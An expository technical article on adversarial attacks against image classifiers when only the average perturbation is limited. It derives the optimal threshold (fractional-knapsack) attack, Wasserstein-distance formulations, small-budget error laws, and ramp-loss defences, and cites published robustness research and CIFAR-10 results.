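# Adversarial attacks under a shared average perturbation budget: choosing which inputs to attack

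## What changes when only the average perturbation is limited

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. For example, an attacker changes the pixel values of a cat photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the classifier labels it "dog". Anyone who tests a classifier against such attacks has to specify how much change is allowed, because otherwise the attacker could paste in a picture of a dog. Under the usual rule, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an altered input x′ is a valid adversarial example if its distance from the original x is at most some small number ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong.

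An average limit restricts only the mean size of the changes over all the inputs the classifier receives, whereas a per-input limit holds every change to the same maximum size. Under an average limit ε, the attacker can leave some images alone and change others by more than ε, so the same value of ε may allow many more errors. How many more depends on how much each input must change before the classifier gets it wrong.

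### Distances and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, and a perturbation is the list of changes to those numbers. A norm measures the size of a perturbation with a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend their use by arguing that a classifier that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

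For a given classifier f and norm, every input x with true label y has a distance to misclassification, the size of the smallest perturbation that produces an error:

$$r(x) = \inf\{\|x' - x\| : f(x') \neq y\}.$$

If the classifier already gets x wrong, r(x) is zero. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) base their analysis on r(x) in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. They count a point on the boundary between right and wrong as an error, so a perturbation of size r(x) is enough to cause one.

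Write Adv(x) for whatever the attacker returns in place of x. A uniform budget requires ‖Adv(x) − x‖ ≤ ε for every single x. The attacker can cause an error on x exactly when r(x) ≤ ε, and the error rate is therefore the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε. An average budget requires only

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\|\mathrm{Adv}(x) - x\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where D is the distribution that the inputs come from (in experiments a test set stands in for it). Untouched inputs enter this mean as zeros, and those zeros pay for perturbations larger than ε elsewhere. Any attack that respects the uniform budget also respects the average one, so the change of rule can never hurt the attacker.

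### Ten inputs under the same limit

Take ten equally likely inputs, with the distances in the left column below, and set ε = 0.25. Suppose the uniform attacker uses the full allowance on every input. The strategic attacker has only an average budget to meet, so it can divide a total of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 among the inputs in any way.

| r(x) | Uniform attacker spends | Outcome | Strategic attacker spends | Outcome |
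|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | error | 0 | error |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | error | 0.1 | error |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | error | 0.2 | error |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | correct | 0.3 | error |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | correct | 0.4 | error |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | correct | 0.6 | error |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | correct | 0.9 | error |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | correct | 0 | correct |
| 2 | 0.25 | correct | 0 | correct |
| 3 | 0.25 | correct | 0 | correct |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **3 errors** | **2.5** | **7 errors** |

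Both attackers use a total perturbation of 2.5. The uniform attacker causes two new errors, on the inputs at distances 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary, which needed only 0.3 in total. The other 2.2, or 88 per cent of the total, causes no new errors: 0.25 goes to an input that was already misclassified, 0.2 pushes the two new errors further past the boundary than necessary, and 1.75 goes to seven inputs that stay correctly classified.

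The uniform attacker would cause no more errors by avoiding waste. If it stopped at the boundary and skipped the inputs it couldn't flip, it would get the same three errors with a mean perturbation of 0.03, but the rule would still forbid using the unused perturbation on the input that needs 0.3, just over the limit. An average budget allows this transfer, so the strategic attacker can use 0.9 on one input, more than three times the mean. The next input needs 1.2, and flipping it as well would raise the mean to 0.37, which is over the budget. The attack in the table therefore perturbs the inputs that need less than an attack threshold γ and returns the rest unchanged, where γ can be any value above 0.9 and no higher than 1.2.

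The average budget, which limits the attacker, is easy to confuse with the mean of r(x) over the data, which describes the classifier. Carlini and colleagues list that mean as a common measure of robustness, alongside the worst-case loss under a uniform budget. It equals the average budget the attacker needs to flip every input, which is 0.87 in the example. For smaller budgets, the mean is a poor guide to how many inputs the attacker can flip. If ten inputs all sit at distance 0.87, the mean is the same, but an average budget of 0.25 flips only two of them, since two use 1.74 of the total 2.5 and the remaining 0.76 is too little for a third. The strategic attacker benefits when distances are uneven, because a few large distances can keep the mean high even when many inputs are easy to flip.

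### The Wasserstein distance

Theorists usually state the average budget as a limit on the distance between the distribution of clean data, D, and the distribution of attacked data, D̃. The clean data is like sand heaped over the space of possible inputs, deeper where inputs are more common, and an attack moves sand from place to place. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest average distance the grains must move to turn one heap into the other.

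Labels need separate care. A data point is a pair (x, y) of an image and its true label, and an attacker who could change y for free would create errors without touching a pixel. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, rule this out by giving such moves an infinite cost:

$$d\big((x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2)\big) = \begin{cases} \|x_1 - x_2\| & \text{if } y_1 = y_2,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

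A transport plan, or coupling, is a joint distribution π over pairs of data points whose first member follows D and whose second follows D̃. It records how much mass goes from where to where. With Π(D, D̃) for the set of all such plans, the distance of order p is

$$W_p(D,\tilde D) = \Big(\inf_{\pi \in \Pi(D,\tilde D)} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(z,\tilde z)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad 1 \le p < \infty,$$

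and for p = ∞ the longest move replaces the average (strictly, the essential supremum, which ignores moves of probability zero). Order 1 gives the average budget and order ∞ the uniform one. Orders in between punish long moves more heavily than order 1 but do not forbid them. With p = 2 and ε = 0.25, the ten inputs above allow a total of 10 × 0.25² = 0.625 in squared distances. The inputs at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 use up 0.30 of that and the input at 0.6 would need another 0.36, so the attacker ends with five errors, between the three of the uniform budget and the seven of the average one.

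The order p of the Wasserstein distance is separate from the order of the norm inside d, though the notation makes them easy to confuse. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, interpret p as controlling how freely an attack can distribute perturbation between images, and the norm's order as controlling how freely it can do so between the pixels of one image. Many experiments combine an ℓ∞ norm with a Wasserstein distance of order 1.

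In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The network classified 84.59 per cent correctly without an attack. At the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the strongest attack they tried reduced this to 55.54 per cent under the uniform budget, 25.19 per cent at order 2 and 12.89 per cent under the average budget. The strongest attack differed between budgets, but their own search method alone gave 58.54 per cent under the uniform budget and the same figures for the other two. The average budget did not require enormous perturbations. The attack newly flipped roughly 72 per cent of the pictures, and a mean of 8/255 over all the pictures comes to about 11/255 each if spread over only those.

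### From an attack to a distance, and back

The link between an attacker's mean perturbation and the Wasserstein distance is a short argument, equation 7 in Kumar and colleagues. Let the attacker replace each clean pair (x, y) by (Adv(x), y), and let D̃ be the distribution of the results. Matching every clean image with its own attacked version is one possible transport plan between D and D̃. No label changes, so the plan never incurs the infinite cost, and its average cost is exactly the mean perturbation. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, which cannot exceed the cost of this one:

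$$W_1(D,\tilde D) \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\|\mathrm{Adv}(x) - x\|_2.$$

They state it for the ℓ2 norm, but nothing in the argument depends on that choice.

The Wasserstein distance can be strictly smaller than the mean perturbation. Suppose that two images with the same label lie at distance 1 from each other and an attacker turns each into the other. The mean perturbation is 1, but the distribution is unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance is 0. Because the Wasserstein distance never exceeds the mean perturbation, a defender's guarantee that covers every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the clean data also covers every attack whose mean perturbation is at most ε.

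In the other direction, a distribution within the limit corresponds to an attacker who follows the transport plan with the smallest average perturbation. This plan may split the mass of a single input and send the parts to different places, which an attacker can imitate by choosing at random where to move that input. For a finite test set of N inputs with given candidate perturbations, Le and colleagues note that some optimal attack uses at most N + 1 destinations and so splits at most one input. An attacker with an average budget is therefore, for practical purposes, equivalent to a worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball of order 1.

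### Where the strategic attacker comes from

The idea of a shared budget predates the strategic attacker. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, Staib and Jegelka (2017) compared an adversary who can perturb each example by up to ε with one who can move the whole data distribution by up to ε in Wasserstein distance. They proved that the distributional adversary does at least as much damage at every order p, with equality at p = ∞. Their proof uses the same step as equation 7, treating the attack as a transport plan and noting that the best plan requires no more movement than the attack. They also showed that, for losses that vary smoothly enough with the input, finding the worst distribution amounts to moving all the points jointly under a budget on total deviation. They remarked that this fits the intuition that some examples are more susceptible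 than others. When they trained networks on handwritten digits against such an adversary, the adversary's budgets for individual examples clustered more closely around the overall limit of 0.1 as p increased, as the theory predicts.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, likewise perturbed the data distribution within a Wasserstein ball, replacing the hard limit with a penalty on the distance moved. The goal of both works was better training methods, and neither describes an attacker who chooses which inputs are worth attacking.

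That figure appears in section 6 of Kumar and colleagues, in a remark after equation 7. They wanted a certificate, a proved lower bound on accuracy, that would hold when the size of the change varies from input to input, as it does with natural changes in light and weather. They bounded the distance by the mean perturbation and pointed out that an attacker under this limit "can be strategic". The attacker returns an image unchanged if it is already misclassified or would need a very large perturbation to become so, and uses the saved budget to attack a greater number of vulnerable images.

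Kumar and colleagues then turned the remark into a procedure. For each image, they ran an existing attack that searches for a small perturbation sufficient to cause an error. They applied the perturbation if its ℓ2 norm was below γ and otherwise left the image unchanged. Raising γ produces more errors but also a larger mean perturbation, so γ alone controls the trade-off. They presented this threshold as an efficient rule but did not prove it optimal. Its optimality follows from a knapsack argument that Ho-Nguyen and Wright had already set out for the worst-case distribution.

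Bai and colleagues say that a good attack perturbs images near the boundary only slightly and those farther away more. In the ten-input example, this holds only up to the threshold. Among the six inputs that the strategic attacker chooses to flip, the perturbation rises with distance from 0.1 to 0.9. The attacker leaves the more distant inputs unchanged because it aims to cause as many errors as possible, and flipping one input at distance 3 would take 0.5 more perturbation than flipping all six of the others combined.

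### A different use of the same distance

The phrase "Wasserstein attack" also has a second meaning. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) measure a perturbation by the work needed to move brightness between pixels within a single image. Sliding the whole image one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure, although it can change individual pixel values by the maximum amount and so be very large in ℓ∞. Turning every pixel slightly greyer can be small in ℓ∞ but large by this measure, because brightness has to move across the image. With a limit equivalent to moving 10 per cent of the brightness by one pixel, their attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7 per cent to 3 per cent.

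Although that attack measures distance between images in a new way, it works under a uniform budget. Every image has the same limit, and any budget left unused on one image can't be used on another. An average budget can use the same distance measure while letting the attacker divide the budget unevenly across images. Kumar and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly, as do Wong and colleagues when they contrast their attack with perturbing the underlying data distribution. The two approaches can be combined, because the cost d accepts any distance between images, including the work of moving brightness between pixels. An attacker could then spread an average budget of such movement over a collection of images.

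## The best strategy and its trade-off between errors and budget

A strategic attacker causes the most errors by flipping inputs in order of their distance to misclassification, smallest first, until the average budget runs out. Kumar and colleagues did not give a proof, but it takes only a few lines and leads to formulas for the error rate at any budget if the distances are known.

### Why the cheapest inputs come first

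With N equally likely inputs, an average budget of ε allows a total perturbation of Nε. Removing wasted perturbation from any attack within that total keeps every error and never raises the total. The resulting attack either leaves an input unchanged or moves it by exactly r(x).

Suppose an attack flips an input at distance 0.9 and leaves alone an input at distance 0.4. Flipping the nearer input instead would cause the same number of errors with 0.5 less total perturbation. The same swap reduces the total whenever an attack flips a farther input and leaves a nearer one alone. After a finite number of swaps, no such pair remains, and the attack flips the k inputs with the smallest distances. Because the swaps never change the number of errors, no attack can cause k errors with less total perturbation. The attacker should therefore flip inputs in order of increasing distance until the remaining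 budget is too small for the next one.

An inequality extends the result to infinitely many inputs and to attackers who act at random. Let a(x) be the probability that the attacker causes an error on x. This costs at least a(x)r(x) on average, so an attack within the budget has E[a(x)r(x)] ≤ ε. Let a\*(x) describe the threshold attack, which equals 1 when r(x) is below γ and 0 when it is above, with γ set so that the attack uses the whole budget. Then for every x

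$$\big(a^*(x)-a(x)\big)\Big(1-\frac{r(x)}{\gamma}\Big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

because below the threshold neither factor is negative and above it neither is positive. Averaging over the inputs and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a^*]-\mathbb{E}[a]\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon-\mathbb{E}[a\,r]}{\gamma}\ \ge\ 0,$$

so the threshold attack causes at least as many errors as any other. Every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the clean data corresponds to some such randomised attack, which makes the threshold attack the worst case over the whole Wasserstein ball. It is also simple to carry out. An attacker who has settled on γ needs to know only r(x) to decide what to do with x, and can deal with inputs one at a time as they arrive.

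### A knapsack with one divided item

The knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable load into a bag that holds a limited weight. Here the items are the inputs, the weight of each is its distance, and the capacity of the bag is the total budget. The problem is computationally hard in general when items must be packed whole. The fractional version, which allows part of an item to be packed, is easy to solve by taking items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight and cutting the last one to fit.

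Ho-Nguyen and Wright arrive at the fractional problem from the worst-case distribution. Input i has probability pᵢ, and the attacker moves an amount vᵢ of that probability to the boundary, leaving the rest where it was. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i r_i v_i\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le v_i\le p_i,$$

and does so by raising each vᵢ to its maximum in order of increasing distance until the budget binds.

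In the ten-input example with ε = 0.25, the six new errors use exactly the total budget of 2.5, so the example does not show what happens to the cut item. With ε = 0.3, the total budget is 3, which leaves 0.5 after those six errors, but the next input needs a perturbation of 1.2. The best strategy is to flip that input with probability 0.5/1.2, or 41.7 per cent, which gives 7.417 expected errors out of 10, or an expected error rate of 74.2 per cent.

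Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, state the general formula. Sort the distances in increasing order and let j be the number of inputs, including those already wrong, that the budget covers in full. If j is less than N, the worst-case error rate is

$$\frac{j+p^*}{N},\qquad p^*=\frac{N\varepsilon-\sum_{i\le j} r_i}{r_{j+1}}.$$

They credit the result to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt, who derived it in 2016. They themselves study planning under uncertainty, where a decision must keep a system out of an unsafe state with high probability for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The mathematics is the same, except that an unsafe state replaces a misclassified input.

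Tossing a coin for the last input meets the budget only in expectation. In the example with ε = 0.3, the mean perturbation is 0.37 if the attacker attacks the extra input and 0.25 if it doesn't. An attacker who must stay within 0.3 every time has to stop at seven errors. The expected number of errors under the two versions of the rule always differs by less than one, or less than 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images.

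The cut-off on distance is optimal only because every error is worth the same to the attacker. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, study an adversary who wants to widen the gap between two groups in how often a classifier decides in their favour. If the groups make up 10 and 90 per cent of the data, one changed decision shifts the smaller group's rate nine times as much as it would shift the larger group's. The adversary still solves a fractional knapsack problem, but it ranks inputs by value per unit of budget used. Under an average budget, it will therefore perturb a member of the smaller group up to nine times as far as a member of the larger group to change a decision. Sorting N inputs takes on the order of N log N steps, so choosing which to attack takes little computation in either case.

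### How errors grow with the budget

Let F(γ) be the share of inputs with r(x) ≤ γ. Inputs that are already wrong have distance zero, so F(0) is the error rate without any attack. If the distances vary continuously above zero, an attack with threshold γ has

$$\text{error}=F(\gamma),\qquad \varepsilon=\int_0^{\gamma} r\,dF(r).$$

The attacker picks γ, and the two formulas then give the error rate and its cost. Write f for the density of the distances. Raising the threshold slightly, from γ to γ + dγ, adds f(γ)dγ errors, each costing γ, so the budget rises by γf(γ)dγ. Dividing one by the other gives

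$$\frac{d\,\text{error}}{d\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Each extra unit of budget therefore buys fewer errors as the threshold rises, since the attacker has used up the inputs that were cheaper than γ. For the ten inputs, the curve consists of straight pieces:

| Last input flipped | Average budget | Error rate | Gain per extra 0.01 of budget on the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10% | – |
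| 0.1 | 0.01 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 30% | 5 points |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 40% | 3.3 points |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 60% | 1.7 points |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 70% | 1.1 points |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 80% | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 0.57 | 90% | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.3 points |

The first 0.10 of budget adds 40 percentage points of error, but the last 0.30 adds only 10. The budget curve plots the remaining accuracy, 1 − F(γ), against ε. It falls steeply at first and then flattens.

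Accuracy reaches zero when the budget equals the mean of r, because the integral then covers all the data. If the last input were at distance 30 instead of 3, this budget would rise from 0.87 to 3.57, but the error rate would not change at any budget up to 0.57.

A uniform attacker with limit γ flips the same inputs and also reaches an error rate of F(γ), so the strategic attacker's advantage is the ratio of γ to ε. In the ten-input example, an average budget of 0.25 causes as many errors as a uniform budget of 0.9. The robust accuracy at every uniform limit determines F, so one can compute the budget curve from it without running another attack. Each new error requires a perturbation of at most γ, which means ε is at most γ times the share of newly flipped inputs. An attack that newly flips a tenth of the inputs therefore causes as many errors as a uniform attack with at least ten times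 its budget.

### A price for perturbation

The same worst-case error has a second formula, which approaches it from above. Imagine that the attacker can buy any amount of perturbation at a price of t errors per unit. Flipping x then brings a profit of 1 − t·r(x), and the attacker does so whenever the profit is positive, that is, whenever r(x) is below 1/t. The average profit is the mean of max{0, 1 − t·r(x)}. An attacker with a fixed budget ε can't do better than this profit plus the value tε of the budget itself, so every price gives a ceiling on the error rate. The lowest of these ceilings is the worst-case error:

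$$\sup_{W_1(D,\tilde D)\le\varepsilon}\Pr_{\tilde D}(\text{error})=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\varepsilon t+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\max\{0,\,1-t\,r(x)\}\big]\Big\}.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright take this from Blanchet and Murthy and build their analysis on it. In the ten-input example with ε = 0.25, setting t = 1 gives 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, the correct answer. Setting t = 2 gives 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, a valid but loose upper bound. The best t is 1/γ, the slope of the error curve, because that is the rate at which extra budget adds errors at the threshold.

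The formula reduces an infinite-dimensional search over all possible distributions to a search over a single number. It holds for any data distribution, not only for finite test sets.

### Which classifier resists best

A defender who can choose among classifiers wants the one with the lowest worst-case error at the budget in question. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that this means making the smallest distances large on average. The relevant quantity is the conditional value-at-risk, a measure of the average outcome in the worst cases. For the distances, it is the mean of the smallest share ρ of them:

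$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(r)=\sup_{t>0}\Big\{t+\tfrac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{0,\,r(x)-t\}\big]\Big\}.$$

For ρ between 0 and 1, they prove that the worst-case error rate is at most ρ exactly when ρ·CVaR_ρ(r) ≥ ε. This condition corresponds directly to the knapsack. To cause errors on the nearest 70 per cent of the ten inputs, the attacker must cover seven distances with a mean of 2.5/7, or 0.357, and 0.7 × 0.357 equals the budget of 0.25. Their result extends one that Xie proved for finite data sets.

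The classifier with the lowest worst-case error at budget ε is therefore also the one with the largest conditional value-at-risk when ρ is set to that lowest error rate. Because ρ depends on ε, the ranking of two classifiers can change with the budget. For example, a second classifier might get every input right, with each at distance 0.15. At a budget of 0.01, its error rate is 6.7 per cent, against 20 per cent for the classifier in the ten-input example. At 0.10, its error rate is 66.7 per cent against 50, and at 0.15 it misclassifies every input.

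For very small budgets, the preferred classifier has a simple description. On a finite data set, as long as the budget is too small to flip even one input with certainty, the worst-case error is

$$F(0)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta},$$

where η is the smallest distance among the correctly classified inputs. The attacker spends everything on the nearest input. Ho-Nguyen and Wright conclude that the best classifier for a small enough budget makes the fewest errors on clean data and, among those that do, has the largest η. This is the maximum-margin classifier, a long-established goal in machine learning. Training against a uniform budget gives a weaker incentive. If a classifier can keep every input further than ε from the boundary, it has no robust errors left to remove, and the training objective doesn't reward a larger margin. The result for the average budget holds only in a narrow range, though.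 With 10,000 equally weighted images, ε must be less than one ten-thousandth of the margin.

### A training problem for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier the distance has a formula, so the defender's whole problem becomes explicit. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, such a classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, where the weights w and the offset b are what training adjusts. The distance to misclassification is

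$$r(x)=\frac{\max\{0,\;y(w\cdot x+b)\}}{\|w\|_*},$$

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, which is the Euclidean length for ℓ2 perturbations and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ ones. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no prediction. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use this freedom to set ‖w‖\* equal to the price t, and the problem of finding the most robust classifier becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\ \varepsilon\|w\|_*+\mathbb{E}\big[L(y(w\cdot x+b))\big],\qquad L(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\le 0,\\ 1-s & 0<s<1,\\ 0 & s\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

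The function L is called the ramp loss. Its two flat parts correspond to the inputs that the strategic attacker leaves unchanged. An input with s ≤ 0 is already misclassified and counts as one error, however far it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. An input with s ≥ 1 adds no loss because its distance from the boundary is at least the attack threshold, 1/‖w‖\*. The more familiar hinge loss, max{0, 1 − s}, equals the ramp loss for correctly classified inputs but keeps growing for misclassified ones, so a few badly mislabelled points can strongly influence training.

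Earlier work had derived similar problems for other losses. Le and colleagues cite Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) for tractable convex versions of linear classification against a Wasserstein ball, derived using a link with regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights. There, the defender adds the penalty and keeps the original loss, such as the logistic loss. When the loss is the error count itself, the defender still adds the penalty but also replaces the error count with a softer, ramp-shaped loss.

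Ho-Nguyen and Wright compared smoothed versions of the two losses on artificial data with ten features and 10,000 training points. They gave about 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the training points the wrong label and moved those points further from the true boundary. As the share of mislabelled points increased, the hinge-loss classifier's error on clean test data rose steeply, while the ramp-loss classifier's error was much more stable. The ramp-loss classifier's conditional value-at-risk was also at least as high as the hinge-loss classifier's at every ρ, so a strategic attacker would have needed at least as much budget to reach any given error rate. However, the mislabelled points were of the kind that hurts the hinge loss most. Ho-Nguyen and Wright described the experiments as a "proof of concept".

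The ramp loss isn't convex, so a training algorithm may settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In tests on cleanly separable data, the algorithm reached the same solution from all 20 random starting points once the training set was large enough. The size needed ranged from about 800 points with five features to 12,800 with forty. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also proved that for separable data from certain symmetric distributions, any locally best solution is also the best overall.

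### Very small budgets

The advantage of choosing inputs is proportionally largest when the budget is small. Suppose that correctly classified inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and let f(0) be the density of distances just above zero. A share of about f(0)·s of all inputs is then correctly classified but within a small distance s of an error. A strategic attacker with a low threshold γ gains about f(0)γ in error rate. The newly flipped inputs cost between 0 and γ, or γ/2 on average, so the budget is

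$$\varepsilon\approx\int_0^\gamma r f(0)\,dr=\frac{f(0)\gamma^2}{2}.$$

Solving for γ gives the small-budget law:

$$\text{added error}\approx f(0)\gamma\approx\sqrt{2f(0)\,\varepsilon},$$

compared with f(0)ε under a uniform budget.

If the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then f(0) = 1 and the law is exact. With ε = 0.02, the uniform attacker flips the 2 per cent of inputs within 0.02 of the boundary. The strategic attacker can use a threshold of 0.2 and flips 20 per cent, with a mean perturbation of 0.1 for each flipped input. With a budget a hundred times smaller, the uniform attacker flips 0.02 per cent and the strategic attacker 2 per cent, so the strategic attacker's advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

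The square root slows a defender's progress. Suppose training removes three quarters of the inputs nearest the boundary, so that f(0) falls to a quarter. The error added by a uniform attack also falls to a quarter, but the error added by a strategic attack only halves. Likewise, cutting the attacker's budget to a quarter only halves the error from a strategic attack.

If the density of the distances never exceeds M, the added error is at most √(2Mε) at every budget ε. This is because the attacker needs the least budget when the inputs are packed against the boundary at density M.

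If the nearest correctly classified input is a distance s₀ > 0 from the boundary, every new error requires a perturbation of at least s₀, so the added error is at most ε/s₀. The damage then grows in proportion to the budget instead of its square root. A uniform attacker with a limit below s₀ causes no new errors, but a strategic attacker can still pool the budget and spend it on fewer inputs. If every input is at distance 0.1, an average budget of 0.02 flips one in five of them, while a uniform budget of 0.02 flips none. Every finite test set has some gap, but it is often too small to matter. With 10,000 distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest is typically about 0.0001, and the square-root law holds once the budget is well above 10⁻⁸.

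### Higher orders of the Wasserstein distance

A budget of order p limits the mean of the perturbation size raised to the power p, so flipping an input costs r(x)ᵖ and the attacker can spend εᵖ. The order of the inputs from cheapest to dearest stays the same. The exchange argument therefore goes through unchanged, and the best attack is still a cut-off on distance, with

$$\varepsilon^p=\int_0^\gamma r^p\,dF(r).$$

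At order 2, attacking an input that is twice as far away uses four times as much of the budget, so the attacker runs out at a lower threshold.

In the ten-input example at order 2, the attacker could cause five errors and had 0.325 of its squared budget left, just short of the 0.36 needed to flip the input at 0.6. If the attacker may randomize, it flips that input with a probability of 0.325/0.36, or 90.3 per cent, which raises the expected error rate from 50 to 59.0 per cent.

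Repeating the small-budget calculation with r replaced by rᵖ gives εᵖ ≈ f(0)γ^(p+1)/(p+1), and hence

$$\text{added error}\approx (p+1)^{\frac{1}{p+1}}\big(f(0)\,\varepsilon\big)^{\frac{p}{p+1}}.$$

The exponent is 1/2 at order 1 and approaches 1 as p grows, where the formula becomes the uniform attacker's f(0)ε. For distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives these error rates:

| Order p | Exponent | Error at ε = 0.02 | Error at ε = 0.0002 |
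|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average budget) | 1/2 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10.6% | 0.49% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 6.0% | 0.15% |
| ∞ (uniform budget) | 1 | 2% | 0.02% |

Ehyaei and colleagues find the same exponent and the same factor in p for their group-fairness gap, with extra terms for the sizes of the groups. They prove that the adversary can do at least this much damage, up to a correction that becomes negligible as the budget shrinks. When all the data lie at least s₀ from the boundary, they find that the damage grows in proportion to εᵖ, which matches the direct calculation that each flip then uses at least s₀ᵖ of the budget.

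Yang and Gao (2022) also analyse the worst-case error count over a Wasserstein ball. According to Le and colleagues' summary, their analysis relates the ball's effect on training to its radius and to the density of the data near the decision boundary, the two quantities in the small-budget law. A defender who trains on n examples may want a ball just wide enough to allow for sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. At order 1, setting ε equal to 1/√n would be far too cautious. With n = 10,000 and f(0) = 1, it would mean guarding against 14 percentage points of added error, when the standard error of a measured error rate is at most half a point. A radius that shrinks like 1/n would keep the added error in proportion to the standard error.

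The density f(0) enters the law only through the product f(0)ε, which is the error that a uniform attack adds. If u is that added error, the strategic attack adds about √(2u) at order 1 and about 3^(1/3)·u^(2/3) at order 2. The CIFAR-10 network that Le and colleagues attacked provides a rough check. Their strongest uniform attack lowered its accuracy by 29 percentage points, so the law predicts that strategic attacks would lower it by 76 points at order 1 and 63 at order 2. They lowered it by 72 and 59. This is closer than one could expect from a small-budget approximation when the attack flips most of the test set. The agreement is only suggestive, because it comes from a single network and all three attacks may have missed some errors.

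### Distances that nobody can compute exactly

The analysis above assumes that r(x) is known. Computing it takes one line of arithmetic for a linear classifier, but a neural network's boundary is a complicated surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, and finding the nearest point on it is hard. Le and colleagues likewise note that dividing the budget is tractable once the distances are available, but that computing them exactly can be difficult for nonlinear classifiers.

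Ehyaei and colleagues also name the distances as the main challenge. They solve the equations for the nearest boundary point with a version of Newton's method, whose number of operations per input grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Each step takes about 30 billion operations for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, and more than 3,000 trillion for a typical ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528. The method may also find a boundary point that isn't the nearest. Their alternative computes distances on a grid covering the whole input space, which is infeasible for images because even ten grid points per dimension would make 10^3072 points for CIFAR-10.

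Attackers therefore search for small perturbations that cause an error and use the size of the best one they find. Such an estimate can be too large but never too small, so an error rate calculated from it is one that a real attack can achieve, and the true worst case may be higher. The size of the gap depends on how far off the search is. Write Ê for the error curve based on the estimates and E for the true one. If no estimate exceeds the true distance by more than a factor c, then

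$$\hat E(\varepsilon)\ \le\ E(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \hat E(c\,\varepsilon),$$

because the inputs that the best attack flips would cost at most c times as much at the estimated prices. In the range where the small-budget law holds, estimates that are all 20 per cent too large make the added error look about 9 per cent smaller than it is, compared with 17 per cent under a uniform budget. The difficulty is that a search alone can't reveal c. Establishing it requires a proved lower bound on r(x), since a nearer error that the search missed would leave no trace in its results.

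## Experiments that choose inputs by their distance to misclassification

A minimum-norm attack estimates r(x) by searching for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Most attacks used in robustness tests instead take the limit ε as given and look for any perturbation within it that causes an error, even if a smaller one would be enough.

The best-known minimum-norm attack is the one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. For an image x, it looks for a perturbation δ that makes

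$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta)$$

as small as possible. The function g measures how far the classifier's score for the true label exceeds its best score for any other label, and it drops to zero once the classifier is wrong. With a small constant c, the search favours short perturbations that may fail. With a large c, it favours success at the price of a longer perturbation. The attack tries several values of c and keeps the shortest perturbation that caused an error.

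### One search per image and a sliding cut-off

Kumar and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 test images against an undefended classifier, using the version in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They kept the default settings except for the batch size, which they set to 256 to save time. They then kept only the perturbations shorter than γ and left the other images unchanged, including those on which the search had failed.

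The search is the slow part, but it does not depend on γ, so one run per image is enough for the whole experiment. Each value of γ then gives one point on the budget curve, which ends once γ exceeds the longest perturbation the search found. The accuracy at the end of the curve is the share of images on which the search failed.

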